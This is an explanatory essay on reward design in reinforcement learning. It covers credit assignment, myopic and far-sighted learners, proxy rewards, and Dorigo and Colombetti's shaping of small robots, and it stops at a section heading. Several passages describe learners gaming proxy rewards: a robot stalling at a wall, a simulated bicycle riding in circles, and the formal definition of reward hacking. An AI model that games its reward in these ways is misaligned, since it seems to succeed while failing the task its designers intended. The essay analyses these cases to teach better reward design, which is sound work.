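# Immediate Rewards and Task Goals in Reinforcement Learning

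## Rewarding an action and rewarding a result

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives a numerical reward for what it did or what came of it, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. The term comes from the psychology of animal learning. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement in that field means an event that follows a response and makes that response more likely to recur in the same situation. Engineers use the method for robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models. In every case, the designer must decide whether to reward each action separately or only the result of the whole attempt, and the two choices can produce quite different behaviour even when the aim is the same.

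A small robot must reach a lamp on the far side of a room. One trainer reads a light meter on the robot before and after every move and gives the change in brightness as the reward, so the robot gains points for moving into brighter light and loses points for moving into dimmer light. Another trainer gives ten points when the robot touches the lamp and nothing before that.

The trainer with the light meter has to know that the way to a lamp leads through ever brighter light, and has to be right about this everywhere in the room. The trainer who rewards only arrival just has to recognise when a robot has reached a lamp, but this makes learning harder for the robot. It gets no feedback until it stumbles on the lamp, and then it has to work out which of its moves helped. A robot trained with the light meter gets feedback after every try, though it still has to find out which move raises the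 reading at each spot. Neither trainer tells the robot the best move. As Barto points out, a reward evaluates only the action taken, so the learner has to try other actions to discover whether they would have been better.

### The lamp robot in numbers

Suppose the robot moves along a line, starts three steps from the lamp and receives a reward of 10 when it arrives. Its *state* is the information about its situation that it uses to choose its next move, here its distance from the lamp, 3. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) require a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The robot has three *actions*: forward, back and stay. Its *controller*, also called its policy, maps what it senses to an action. A good controller maps the state 3 to "forward" with probability 1.

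A *reward* is the number that follows an action, here 10 for the move that reaches the lamp and 0 for any other. An *immediate reward* is a score the trainer gives for a single action as soon as the robot has taken it. The *task goal* is the result the designer wants from the whole behaviour (a robot at the lamp), whether or not any reward measures it.

Rewards arrive one after another, so the learner needs a way to add them up. The *return* is their sum over time, usually with less weight on the later ones:

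G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a robot that waits for one move and then walks straight to the lamp receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and its return is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29.

The *optimal action value*, written Q\*, is the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is its Q\* minus the Q\* of the best action available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. From three steps away the figures are these:

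| Action | Moves until arrival | Q\* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3 | 8.10 | 0 |
| Stay | 4 | 7.29 | −0.81 |
| Back | 5 | 6.56 | −1.54 |

A controller with a table like this for every state would not need to look ahead. It could choose the action with the largest value in its current state and still behave optimally in the long run because, as Sutton and Barto explain, Q\* already accounts for the consequences of everything that follows.

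### Credit assignment

The robot has to estimate the values in the table from its own trials, and a reward that comes only at the end makes this slow. The difficulty is in dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions that came before it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as the problem of learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

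On its first trial, the lamp robot moves at random. Suppose it reaches the lamp in 41 moves, 22 forward and 19 backward, and then receives a single reward of 10. If the learner strengthened every move in a successful trial, it would strengthen the 19 backward moves too, and it could learn to move forward only from the surplus of three forward moves per trial.

Q-learning, a better algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps an estimate of Q\* for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the new state. If all the estimates start at zero, the first arrival changes only one of them. Each direct run after that carries information about the reward one step further back, until it reaches the start. If the learner replaces old estimates outright, the first arrival changes "forward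 from one step away" to 10. The next direct run changes "forward from two steps away" to 0.9 × 10, or 9, and the run after that changes "forward from three steps away" to 8.1, the correct value.

From thirty steps away, the same process would take thirty direct runs. Until the information reaches the start, the robot has nothing to guide its first moves and must rely on luck. If it chooses randomly among three actions, it will go straight to the lamp on average once in 27 attempts from three steps away, and once in 59,049 from ten.

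Pignatelli and colleagues observe that feedback in most decision problems is late and noisy and contains little information about its causes, so a learner can hardly tell a lucky outcome from a well-chosen one. The learner also cannot assume that its most recent decisions mattered most. In a small example they give, the agent makes a choice in every state it passes through, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward.

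The light meter removes most of this difficulty. On an open floor, each of the 41 moves gets its own score, 22 positive and 19 negative, so after one trial the robot has usable evidence about every position it visited, even if it never touched the lamp. This is why designers add immediate rewards to tasks whose goal is far off.

### Myopic and far-sighted learners

What an agent learns from a reward also depends on how far ahead it looks. With a discount factor of 0, it considers only the next reward and prefers the action with the highest immediate reward. Sutton and Barto call such an agent *myopic*. A *far-sighted* agent maximises the return, and will accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

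Now a pane of frosted glass stands in the robot's way, in a wide frame that casts a shadow. The light meter reads 4 where the robot stands. It reads 5 one step ahead, against the glass, where the robot can go no farther. It reads 3 one step to the side, in the shadow of the frame, but an open path leads from there to the lamp through readings of 5, 7 and 10. As before, the trainer gives a reward equal to the change in the reading, so the step ahead gets +1 and the steps of the detour get −1, +2, +2 and +3.

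A myopic learner steps up to the glass because that earns +1, while the first step of the detour earns −1. It then stays there, since standing still earns 0 and stepping back would earn −1. In the same room with the same rewards, a far-sighted learner with a discount factor of 0.9 values the detour at −1 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 2.19, or about 4.6, and values going to the glass and staying there at 1. It therefore walks around the glass and reaches the lamp, which the myopic learner never does.

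How much a learner values later rewards depends on its discount factor. At 0.5, the detour is worth only 0.875, so a learner that correctly maximises its return will stop at the glass too. Sutton and Barto set an exercise with a simpler version of this choice. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing on the next step, the other gives nothing immediately and 2 on the next step, and then the learner chooses again. The immediate reward is better at a discount factor of 0, the delayed reward is better at 0.9, and the two are equal at 0.5.

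A learner that looks far ahead can still behave badly, because it can find long routes to reward that its designer never considered and that a myopic learner would miss.

### Two questions about a trained controller

In *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a paper on a method for training mobile robots, Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues distinguish two reasons a trained robot can fail at its task. Either the robot has not learned what its trainers taught it, or it has learned correctly but they taught it the wrong thing. Any trained controller can be checked for both problems.

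The answers can differ widely, as the robot at the frosted glass shows. Suppose the trainer checks whether each move was the one with the highest immediate reward. The myopic robot scores 100 percent because it chose that move when it stepped forward and does so again each time it stands still, but it will never reach the lamp. The robot that walked round the frame scores 75 percent because the first of its four moves received a penalty from the light meter. A trainer who looked only at this score would wrongly keep the myopic robot.

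A perfect training score therefore answers the first question but not the second. The score is calculated from the same rewards used to train the robot, so if those rewards favour the wrong behaviour, the score will too. To answer the second question, somebody has to check the task goal itself, which here means checking whether the robot is at the lamp.

The distinction matters because the two robots need different fixes. A robot that often picks the dimmer direction may need more trials, a better sensor or another learning algorithm. More trials would only make the myopic robot go to the glass more reliably. Its reward or discount factor needs to change instead.

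A reward for results can still leave out something the designer wants. Sutton and Barto describe a hypothetical maze robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and shows no improvement after a good deal of training. They leave the diagnosis as an exercise, but the problem is probably that escaping after ten moves and escaping after ten thousand both give a total reward of 1, so a robot that always gets out eventually already has the highest possible score. If the designer wants a quick escape, a reward of −1 for every move before the exit, which the same chapter gives as the common choice for mazes, would give faster escapes a higher score.

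Researchers call the reward used in training a *proxy reward* when distinguishing it from one that would specify the task goal exactly. The light-meter rewards are a proxy for reaching the lamp, and the maze robot's 1-point reward turned out to be a proxy for getting out fast.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Sutton and Barto argue that a designer should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should earn reward for winning, but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because a program rewarded for captures may find a way to capture pieces even if it loses the game. On this view, the light meter is the same kind of mistake, since it rewards a method of finding lamps.

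They would have designers put such knowledge into the initial controller or the initial value estimates. The lamp robot could start with a habit of moving towards brightness but earn points only on arrival. The habit would fail at the frosted glass, but because standing there earns nothing, further learning could gradually remove the habit. Learning does not remove a reward for brightness, so the step up to the glass would still earn +1 on the thousandth trial.

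The advice does not rule out frequent rewards. The same chapter mentions, without disapproval, robots that learned to walk from a reward on every time step in proportion to their forward motion. It also suggests rewarding the control system of a chemical vat, moment by moment, for the rate at which the vat yields its product, which is what the designer wants. How often a reward comes is a separate matter from whether it rewards the right thing, and the trouble starts when a designer rewards a means to the goal instead of the goal itself.

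Designers still reward actions, mostly because learning from a reward for the result alone can be too slow. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a 1999 review of a book on training small robots, Shalizi thought it would be nice to have a reinforcement program (the software that watches a robot and issues its rewards and punishments) that judged only the robot's overall behaviour. He thought credit assignment was probably the most intractable obstacle to this.

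The same obstacle remains in training language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, credits DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 with showing that rewards for a correct final answer can by themselves elicit sophisticated reasoning. But the survey finds that credit assignment gets harder as the run gets longer, and a language model working as an agent may go through 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a call to the model and an interaction with its environment, before its success or failure is known. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the scarcity of reward in such runs as a fundamental bottleneck. *TRACE* (2026) keeps the reward for the result and adds one for each turn, so that an agent can learn from useful progress even in a run that fails. Like the trainer with the light meter, whoever adds such rewards has to know which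 intermediate steps really are progress.

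## A corridor example: when the best immediate reward leads to the goal

In a small enough task, a trainer can work out exactly which steps are progress. Take a corridor of five cells in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end and the robot at the left-hand end, four moves away. Number the cells by their distance from the goal, so that the robot starts in cell 4 and the goal is cell 0. The robot can move right, move left or stay, and a move into the end wall leaves it where it is. It should arrive as soon as possible, so the true reward is 10 for arrival and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The run ends at the goal. These are the optimal action values:

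| Cell | Right | Stay | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 |

Moving right is the best action in every cell. A myopic learner trained on the arrival reward could learn this only in cell 1, because every action in the other cells earns 0. If the trainer instead rewards each move, which rewards will take a myopic learner to the goal by the shortest route?

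### The ranking condition

A myopic learner acts optimally if, in every state, the action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest Q\*. If several actions tie for the highest reward, all of them must have the highest Q\*, because the learner may take any of them.

To prove this, write V\*(s) for the highest Q\* in state s, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the true rewards. Q\* is the average true reward for an action plus γ times the average V\* of the state that follows. Under the condition, the myopic learner's action in its starting state s₀ has a Q\* equal to V\*(s₀), so

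V\*(s₀) = E[r₁ + γV\*(s₁)]

where E stands for the average over chance. The same holds in s₁, s₂ and every later state, so V\*(s₁) can give way to r₂ + γV\*(s₂), and so on. After n steps,

V\*(s₀) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV\*(sₙ)]

V\* is never more than 10 in the corridor, so the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows. This leaves the myopic learner's return, which equals the best possible return from s₀.

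The last step requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, every action in the corridor has a Q\* of 10, because the robot can always reach the goal later. A robot that stood still forever would then satisfy the condition but earn no reward.

The proof uses only the order of the rewards within each state, so any reward that rises with Q\* within each state is enough, whatever its scale. For example, the trainer could give 0 for staying or moving left and, for moving right, 1,000 in cell 4, 1 in cells 3 and 2, and 0.001 in cell 1. This works because a myopic learner compares rewards only within a cell.

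The advantage is one such reward, since within a state it is Q\* minus a constant. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, proved that it also works for far-sighted learners. Its highest value in every state is 0, so the best return from any state is also 0, and an action's long-run value under this reward equals its immediate reward. The discount factor therefore does not change which actions are best. Other rewards that meet the ranking condition can fail for far-sighted learners. If the trainer gives 3 for moving right, 2 for staying and 1 for moving left, a myopic learner walks straight to the goal, but a far-sighted one can earn more by never arriving. In a similar case from the 1990s, a simulated bicycle earned reward by riding in circles.

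Few trainers can use the advantage itself, because anyone who knows it has already solved the task. Trainers instead guess how the actions rank and hope the guess speeds up learning.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure that gain with the *reward horizon*, roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it can tell from feedback which first action was best. The arrival reward gives the corridor a reward horizon of 4, and a reward that meets the ranking condition can cut it to 1. Laud and DeJong's algorithm samples every plan that fits within the horizon. With three actions and no chance events, a horizon of 4 requires sampling 81 plans, while a horizon of 1 requires only 3.

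The scale of the rewards does affect how fast a learner learns. If rewards are noisy, it needs many trials to tell 0.001 from 0, so Laud and DeJong also require the variance of the returns to be small enough relative to the difference between the best plan and the others. Littman (2022) recommends choosing rewards that make the gap between the best action and the others as large as possible.

### Rewarding better outcomes

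A designer might defend a reward by calling it monotonic in performance, meaning that it rises whenever performance does. This could mean three different things: that the reward correctly ranks the actions available in one state (the condition just proved), that a better outcome always gets a higher reward, or that a better policy always gets a higher total.

In the corridor, every action has one definite result, so a trainer who gives higher rewards for better results also ranks the actions correctly. When results depend on chance, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose one action always gives a performance of 5, while another is a gamble that gives 0 or 9 with equal probability. The certain 5 is better, because the gamble averages only 4.5. If the reward is the square of the performance, a better outcome still always gets a higher reward, but the certain 5 gets 25, while the gamble gets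 an average of (0 + 81)/2, or 40.5. A learner trained on this reward will prefer the gamble to any certain performance below about 6.4. A square-root reward causes the opposite error. The learner will prefer a certain 4, which gets a reward of 2, to the same gamble, which gets an average reward of 1.5 despite its higher average performance.

Only a positive linear rescaling of the score ensures that the learner chooses correctly among all gambles. For any three scores, a gamble between the highest and the lowest that averages to the middle score is as good as getting the middle score for certain. If the reward for the middle score is higher than the gamble's average reward, the learner will still refuse the gamble when slightly improved odds make it the better choice. If the reward is lower, the learner will still take the gamble when slightly worse odds make it the worse choice. The reward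 for the middle score must therefore lie on the straight line between the other two rewards. Since this applies to every three scores, the reward must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the score.

The result is familiar from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) applied it to reinforcement learning in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and found that a monotonic change to the rewards can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had already proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, apart from positive linear rescaling, the only change sure to preserve the best policy in every environment is adding a reward based on differences in a score given to each state.

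Squaring rewards can change which sequence of steps has the higher total, even without any chance events, because adding rewards over time works much like averaging over gambles. Two rewards of 5 add up to 10, which is more than the total of 9 from a reward of 0 followed by a reward of 9. After squaring, the totals are 50 and 81, so the second sequence ranks higher. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the ranking when runs differ in length, because it adds more to a long run than to a short one.

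### A robot arm that stopped short

This happened in a control task that Engel and Babuška described in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, a paper for the 2014 congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). They used only one system, a robot arm with one joint and a weight on the end. A motor had to raise the arm quickly from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. The controller chose a new voltage every 0.02 seconds. Each experiment had 200 trials of 2 seconds each.

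Engel and Babuška compared three rewards, running 50 experiments with each. All three penalised the arm's angle error, with a weight of 5, and its speed, with a weight of 0.1. The first penalty used the squares of these quantities, the second their absolute values and the third their square roots, so each reward rose whenever the angle error or the speed fell. The table gives the steady-state error, which is the average error over the last 25 samples of each experiment. It also shows how much of the total penalty in one typical run came from the large error at the start.

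| Penalty | Mean steady-state error | Share of penalty from roughly the first ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.1416 | over 90% |
| Absolute value | 0.0452 | about 60% |
| Square root | 0.2492 | about 40% |

If the errors are in radians, like the other angles in the paper, they come to about 8, 3 and 14 degrees.

The squared penalty left an error three times as large as the absolute penalty did, although the motor could have corrected it and the reward did not penalize voltage. Squaring makes high speeds and large early errors count for far more than a small error at the end, and discounting further reduces the weight of the late error. Engel and Babuška show this with two controllers, one that stops short of horizontal and one that reaches it. The controller that stops short slows down earlier, so it receives a smaller penalty for speed. Under discounting, the penalty for its remaining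 error never outweighs this advantage, however long the trial lasts, so the squared penalty favors stopping short.

The squared penalty did make training faster. Performance took 20 seconds of practice to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual improvement, compared with 60 seconds under the absolute penalty.

The square-root penalty left the largest error, although by the same reasoning it should have left the smallest, since it gives late errors the most weight. Learning was unstable, with some experiments ending almost exactly on target and others in persistent oscillation, and Engel and Babuška could not explain why. So the square-root controllers seem to have failed to learn, while the squared-penalty controllers learned the wrong behavior. Results from one arm and one learning algorithm cannot establish how common either failure is, but they refute the idea that any penalty that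 rises with the error will do.

### Ranking whole policies

A designer could demand more of a proxy reward and ask that it never favour the worse of two complete policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy that meets this demand *unhackable*. Write J₁(π) for the average true return of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy return. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

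J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is better, but it must never reverse them.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more points for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

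Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, even though its true value is lower, 0.6 to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two to choose from. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that one's. The set of all stochastic policies that depend only on the current state is one example. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or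 both rank the policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.

A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. In an open set of policies, unless two rewards rank all policies the same way, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other while keeping the policy in the set. The theorem still applies if the comparison is limited to all policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or to all policies that are almost deterministic.

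*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) notes that the advantage can replace the reward as a proxy without changing how policies rank by value from each starting state. If the corridor robot waits once and then walks to the goal, its true return is 6.56, which is 0.73 below the best possible, and its advantages add up to the same difference, −0.73.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, are an exception. Skalse and colleagues claimed that on any finite set, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim slightly. If the set contains only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only give the same ranking, reverse it or tie them, so no such partner exists. The claim holds when the policies' visit counts (how often each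 policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted) do not all lie on one line. Some infinite sets that contain no open set allow such partners, and others do not.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable if some excellent policy earns little proxy reward, even if no learner would ever find that policy, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also considers a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. By that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

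The theorem also matters less for myopic learners, which never compare the returns of whole policies. The corridor reward of 3, 2 and 1 is hackable because standing still forever earns a higher total than walking to the goal. Yet a myopic learner trained on this reward walks straight to the goal.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to learners that have the right reward but wrong predictions about what their actions will lead to. On a set of policies that contains an open set, a wrong model of the environment will reverse the order of some pair of policies, unless it orders them all correctly or rates them all the same. How large the reversals can get depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what follows an action are off by at most δ in total. No pair of policies can then be reversed by more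 than ε on both sides if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

At a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantee covers reversals larger than 100δ, and at 0.99 only those larger than 10,000δ. At 0 the problem disappears, because a policy's value no longer depends on what follows an action. Wrong predictions cannot mislead this myopic learner, but the learner depends entirely on the trainer to get the reward right in each state.

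### A wall across the corridor

We now add a wall across the corridor between cells 3 and 2, and a five-cell side passage that runs alongside the corridor and joins it only at cell 4 and at the goal. The shortest route takes six moves: one sideways into the passage, four along it and one sideways to the goal.

The trainer rewards each move by how much it reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. Before the wall went up, this reward met the ranking condition in every cell. From cell 4, the robot now faces these choices:

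| Action | Immediate reward | Moves until arrival | Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 8 | 4.78 |
| Stay | 0 | 7 | 5.31 |
| Into the passage | −0.12 | 6 | 5.90 |

Ranking the actions by immediate reward reverses their order under Q\* and puts the necessary detour last. The myopic learner moves right into cell 3 and stays at the wall, as it did at the frosted glass, because it would lose 1 point by going back.

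The reward is wrong in only two of the nine cells outside the goal. In the passage and beyond the wall, the correct move always shortens the distance most, so a robot starting in any of those seven cells would reach the goal. A trainer who tested it from random starting points would see it succeed most of the time. But a robot that starts in cell 4 visits only the two bad cells and never reaches the goal.

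The trainer could fix the reward by counting the moves left along the open route instead of measuring straight-line distance. Entering the passage would then earn +1 and moving right would earn −1. But to count those moves, the trainer needs a map that shows the wall, and finding the shortest route on that map already solves the robot's problem. Straight-line distance is convenient because it requires only the goal's position, but it doesn't account for walls, so a controller that was optimal in the open corridor can fail if somebody adds a wall after training.

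## Small robots trained by constant feedback

A trainer can calculate Q\* for a corridor of five cells and check every reward against it, but nobody can do this for a real robot with noisy sensors in a real room. In the 1990s, Marco Dorigo, Marco Colombetti and their collaborators at the Politecnico di Milano trained small wheeled robots, including the AutonoMouse and the AutonoMouse II, by rewarding or punishing moves as the robots made them. The researchers had to decide which moves to reward without knowing Q\*, then find out whether a robot that earned those rewards also did its job.

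Dorigo and Colombetti (1998), in *Robot shaping*, named their method after a term from experimental psychology, where *shaping* means training an animal in increments. In his review of the book, Shalizi describes robots with bumpers, directional sonar and light sensors. Each light sensor averaged the brightness over a wide field, generally half a circle, so it could locate a lamp only roughly. A desktop computer ran the controller and exchanged signals with the robot by cable or modem. The tasks included following a light, running home in the presence of noise, gathering "food" and bringing it home, and looking for a light behind an obstacle.

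### Rules that gain and lose strength

Each controller was a *classifier system*, a type of learning program that John Holland invented. It consists of many rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if the light is on the left, turn left".

At each time step, the sensors put messages on a list. The program finds every rule whose condition matches a message and adds that rule's action to a second list, as a command for the motors or as a message for other rules. If two rules have conflicting actions, the program compares their *strengths*, numbers that reflect how well each rule has done so far. The stronger rule usually prevails, but the program occasionally tries a weaker one. A rule loses some of its strength when it prevails. After sending the motors their command, the program erases the messages and begins the next step.

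The reward for the move then changes the strength of the rules that produced it. If another rule's message triggered one of these rules, part of the change passes back to that rule, and from there to any rule that triggered it. Holland also devised this procedure, called the *bucket brigade* after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. It gives credit to rules that prepare an action without moving the motors themselves.

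Suppose two rules apply when a light is on the left. One turns the robot left, the other turns it right, and both have a strength of 10. If a rule loses a tenth of its strength when it acts and gains 3 for a correct move, the correct rule drops to 9 and then rises to 12 the first time it is chosen. If a rule's chance of being chosen is proportional to its strength, the correct rule now has a 12 in 22 chance, or about 55 percent.

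Rewards can only rank the rules already in the system. A genetic algorithm creates new ones by copying strong rules, swapping parts between them and making small random changes. The new rules then compete with the old. Dorigo and Colombetti modified this algorithm in ways that sped up learning in practice.

Speed mattered because a real robot can make only so many moves in a day. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, saved time in three ways. He ran the software, a parallel system called ALECSYS, on several processors at once, split the task among several classifier systems, and had a trainer guide the robot while it learned, which reduced the number of cycles it needed. Splitting the task also removed a weakness of Holland's design. *A Distributed Q-learning Classifier System for task decomposition in real robot learning*, a Virginia Tech thesis, lists two weaknesses of that design: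 the standard system is monolithic, and the bucket brigade is a complicated way to assign credit. The thesis uses Q-learning to help with both.

### A program as trainer

Dorigo and Colombetti used a reinforcement program, separate from the controller, to give the rewards, though a person could have done it. Urzelai and colleagues describe such a program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour, which learning translates into a working controller. The program only has to score what the robot did, not calculate the correct motor command for every situation.

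The reinforcement program also doesn't depend on how the controller works inside. Shalizi points out that the same program could in principle train a classifier system, a neural network or any other learner, and that Dorigo and Colombetti chose classifier systems for convenience. If a robot fails, the designer can therefore try the same rewards with another learning algorithm, and a second failure of the same kind would suggest that the rewards may be at fault.

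Rewards together with punishments worked better than rewards alone. As Shalizi notes, the book offers no quantitative explanation for this or for the other differences it reports between training methods, but the way rule strengths change suggests a reason. An untrained robot mostly makes mistakes, and punishment lets it learn more from each one. In the earlier example of two rules for a light on the left, suppose the correct rule now has a strength of 12 and the wrong one has 10. When the wrong rule prevails, it loses a tenth of its strength and drops to 9. With rewards alone, it loses nothing more and has a 43 percent chance of prevailing in the next conflict. If punishment takes away another 3, the rule drops to 6 and its chance falls to a third.

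### Basic behaviours and their coordinator

A robot might need to chase lights but run to a shelter when it hears a loud noise. A trainer could reward the whole pattern from the start, which Dorigo and Colombetti call *holistic* shaping. In *modular* shaping, the trainer first teaches one classifier system to chase lights and another to run to the shelter. The trainer then switches off their learning and teaches a third system, the *coordinator*, to choose between them.

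The modular method is faster because each system has fewer rules to search through. Suppose the robot's sensors give four yes-or-no readings about the light and four about noise and shelter. For each reading, a rule's condition can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, so a single system using all eight readings has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible conditions. The two basic systems use four readings each, so each has 81 possible conditions. The coordinator has nine if its only inputs are whether each basic system proposes to act, which brings the total to 171.

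*Robot shaping* (Dorigo and Colombetti, 1994), an article that shares its main title with the later book, compared three kinds of controller: monolithic controllers, controllers with several systems on a single level, and hierarchical controllers that had to learn coordination as well as the basic responses. Results were best when both the controller and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. According to Shalizi, modular shaping suited controllers with several specialised systems, while monolithic controllers did better with holistic shaping.

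Choosing rewards for a basic behaviour was often not too hard. Choosing them for the coordinator was harder, because rewarding its choices one at a time had to produce the right behaviour overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that the light-chasing robot's moves towards the light succeed 95 percent of the time and its moves towards the shelter only 80 percent, and that each success earns +1 and each failure −1. For convenience, the trainer gives the coordinator whatever reward the chosen system earns. Choosing the light then brings an average of 0.9 per move, and choosing the shelter 0.6. The coordinator learns to chase lights during a noise, even though both basic systems have correct rewards and have learned from them.

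A better program would reward the coordinator for choosing the shelter whenever there is a noise. But then the designer must know which choice is right in every combination of circumstances and be able to see which system is in control. For Shalizi, the drawback of modular shaping is that the trainer needs some knowledge of how the robot produces its behaviour. The ranking condition is also harder to meet here than in the corridor, because the long-run value of handing control to one system depends on how well that system performs and on when the coordinator will take control away. Shalizi still thinks the effort is worthwhile, since specifying the rewards is generally much easier than writing the whole controller by hand.

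The robots learned fairly quickly and reached high performance, higher on basic behaviours than on complex ones. Simulated robots did better than real ones, but Dorigo and Colombetti's 1994 article reports that the simulation results carried over smoothly to real robots. These findings are consistent if the same designs performed best in both settings and the real robots made more mistakes.

Trained robots could also adapt to damage. Dorigo's AutonoMouse learned to approach a light under several conditions of noise and "lesion", meaning deliberate damage to the robot. Shalizi describes some of the lesions in the book as fairly drastic and says that the robots adapted with success, "if not perhaps aplomb". They could adapt because the reward was based on results in the room. If a robot's left motor is weak, the command that used to drive it straight at the lamp now makes it veer, and the rule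 behind that command loses strength. The reinforcement program does not have to change, because the robot should still approach the lamp. If the damage is to a sensor that the reinforcement program relies on, however, the rewards could be wrong.

### When the trainer cannot see what the robot is doing

Some tasks require memory. Suppose a robot must alternate between two lamps, A and B. Halfway between them, the correct move depends on which lamp it visited last, but its sensors give the same readings in both cases. The readings alone are not a complete state in Sutton and Barto's sense, and no reward can teach a controller to make the right choice from them. If each lamp went out for a while after a visit, the readings would be enough.

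Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) distinguish *pseudosequences*, in which the robot can choose each action from what it currently senses, from *proper sequences*, in which the choice also depends on an internal state, such as a stored note that the next target is B. They trained simulated robots to perform proper sequences and found that learning improved when the robot and the trainer could send each other signals.

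If a robot signals its current target, the trainer can judge moves that would otherwise be ambiguous. Suppose the robot has just reached A and rolls away towards B. It may have updated its record of the target from A to B and steered correctly. Or it may have failed to update the record, and a bad steering rule then sent it away from A. Without the signal, the two cases look identical to an observer. A reward would strengthen the right rules in the first case but both errors in the second.

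Colombetti and Dorigo also tried avoiding the problem. They taught the robot to coordinate its behaviour in a simpler setting, where the trainer could judge every move, and then transferred what it had learned to the more complex one.

The robot also had a *reinforcement sensor*, which registered whether the trainer's last signal was a reward or a punishment. In an ordinary classifier system, a punishment weakens a rule, but rules cannot respond to the punishment itself. With the sensor, a rule can have the condition "the last move brought a punishment", and this allowed rules for recovering from errors to develop. For instance, a robot that has lost track of its target could switch targets after a punishment. Such a rule works only while the trainer is there to send signals, so a designer who plans to remove the trainer would need to test the robot without the trainer's signals.

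### Adding a reward for arrival

All of this depends on a trainer who judges moves correctly. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) asked what a robot can gain from a trainer who sometimes misjudges them. They used Q-learning to train a simulated robot in a grid world, combining a delayed reward for reaching the target with immediate rewards from a trainer who judged whether each action helped it get there.

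The delayed reward can outweigh a bad immediate one if the learner looks far enough ahead. In the corridor with a wall across it, the reward for reducing straight-line distance gave +1 for the step towards the wall and −0.12 for the necessary step into the side passage. With a reward of 10 for arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth about 8.9 in total. Stepping towards the wall first is worth at most about 7.3, because the robot must then come back and take the detour. A robot that has learned these values will enter the passage at once.

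Adding the two rewards is not always safe. If the trainer also gave +1 for every push against the wall because the push was in the right direction, a robot that walked to the wall and pushed forever would have a return of 10. That is higher than the return from taking the detour, so the arrival reward would no longer correct the trainer's error. Caironi and Dorigo proposed two algorithms, TL and MTL, that could use immediate rewards even where these were locally misleading. They tested both against plain Q-learning and two earlier algorithms by Steven Whitehead that also used a trainer's rewards. A small grid lets an experimenter control exactly how often the trainer errs, but it has none of the sensor noise and mechanical problems that affected the AutonoMouse.

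### The Behavior Analysis and Training method

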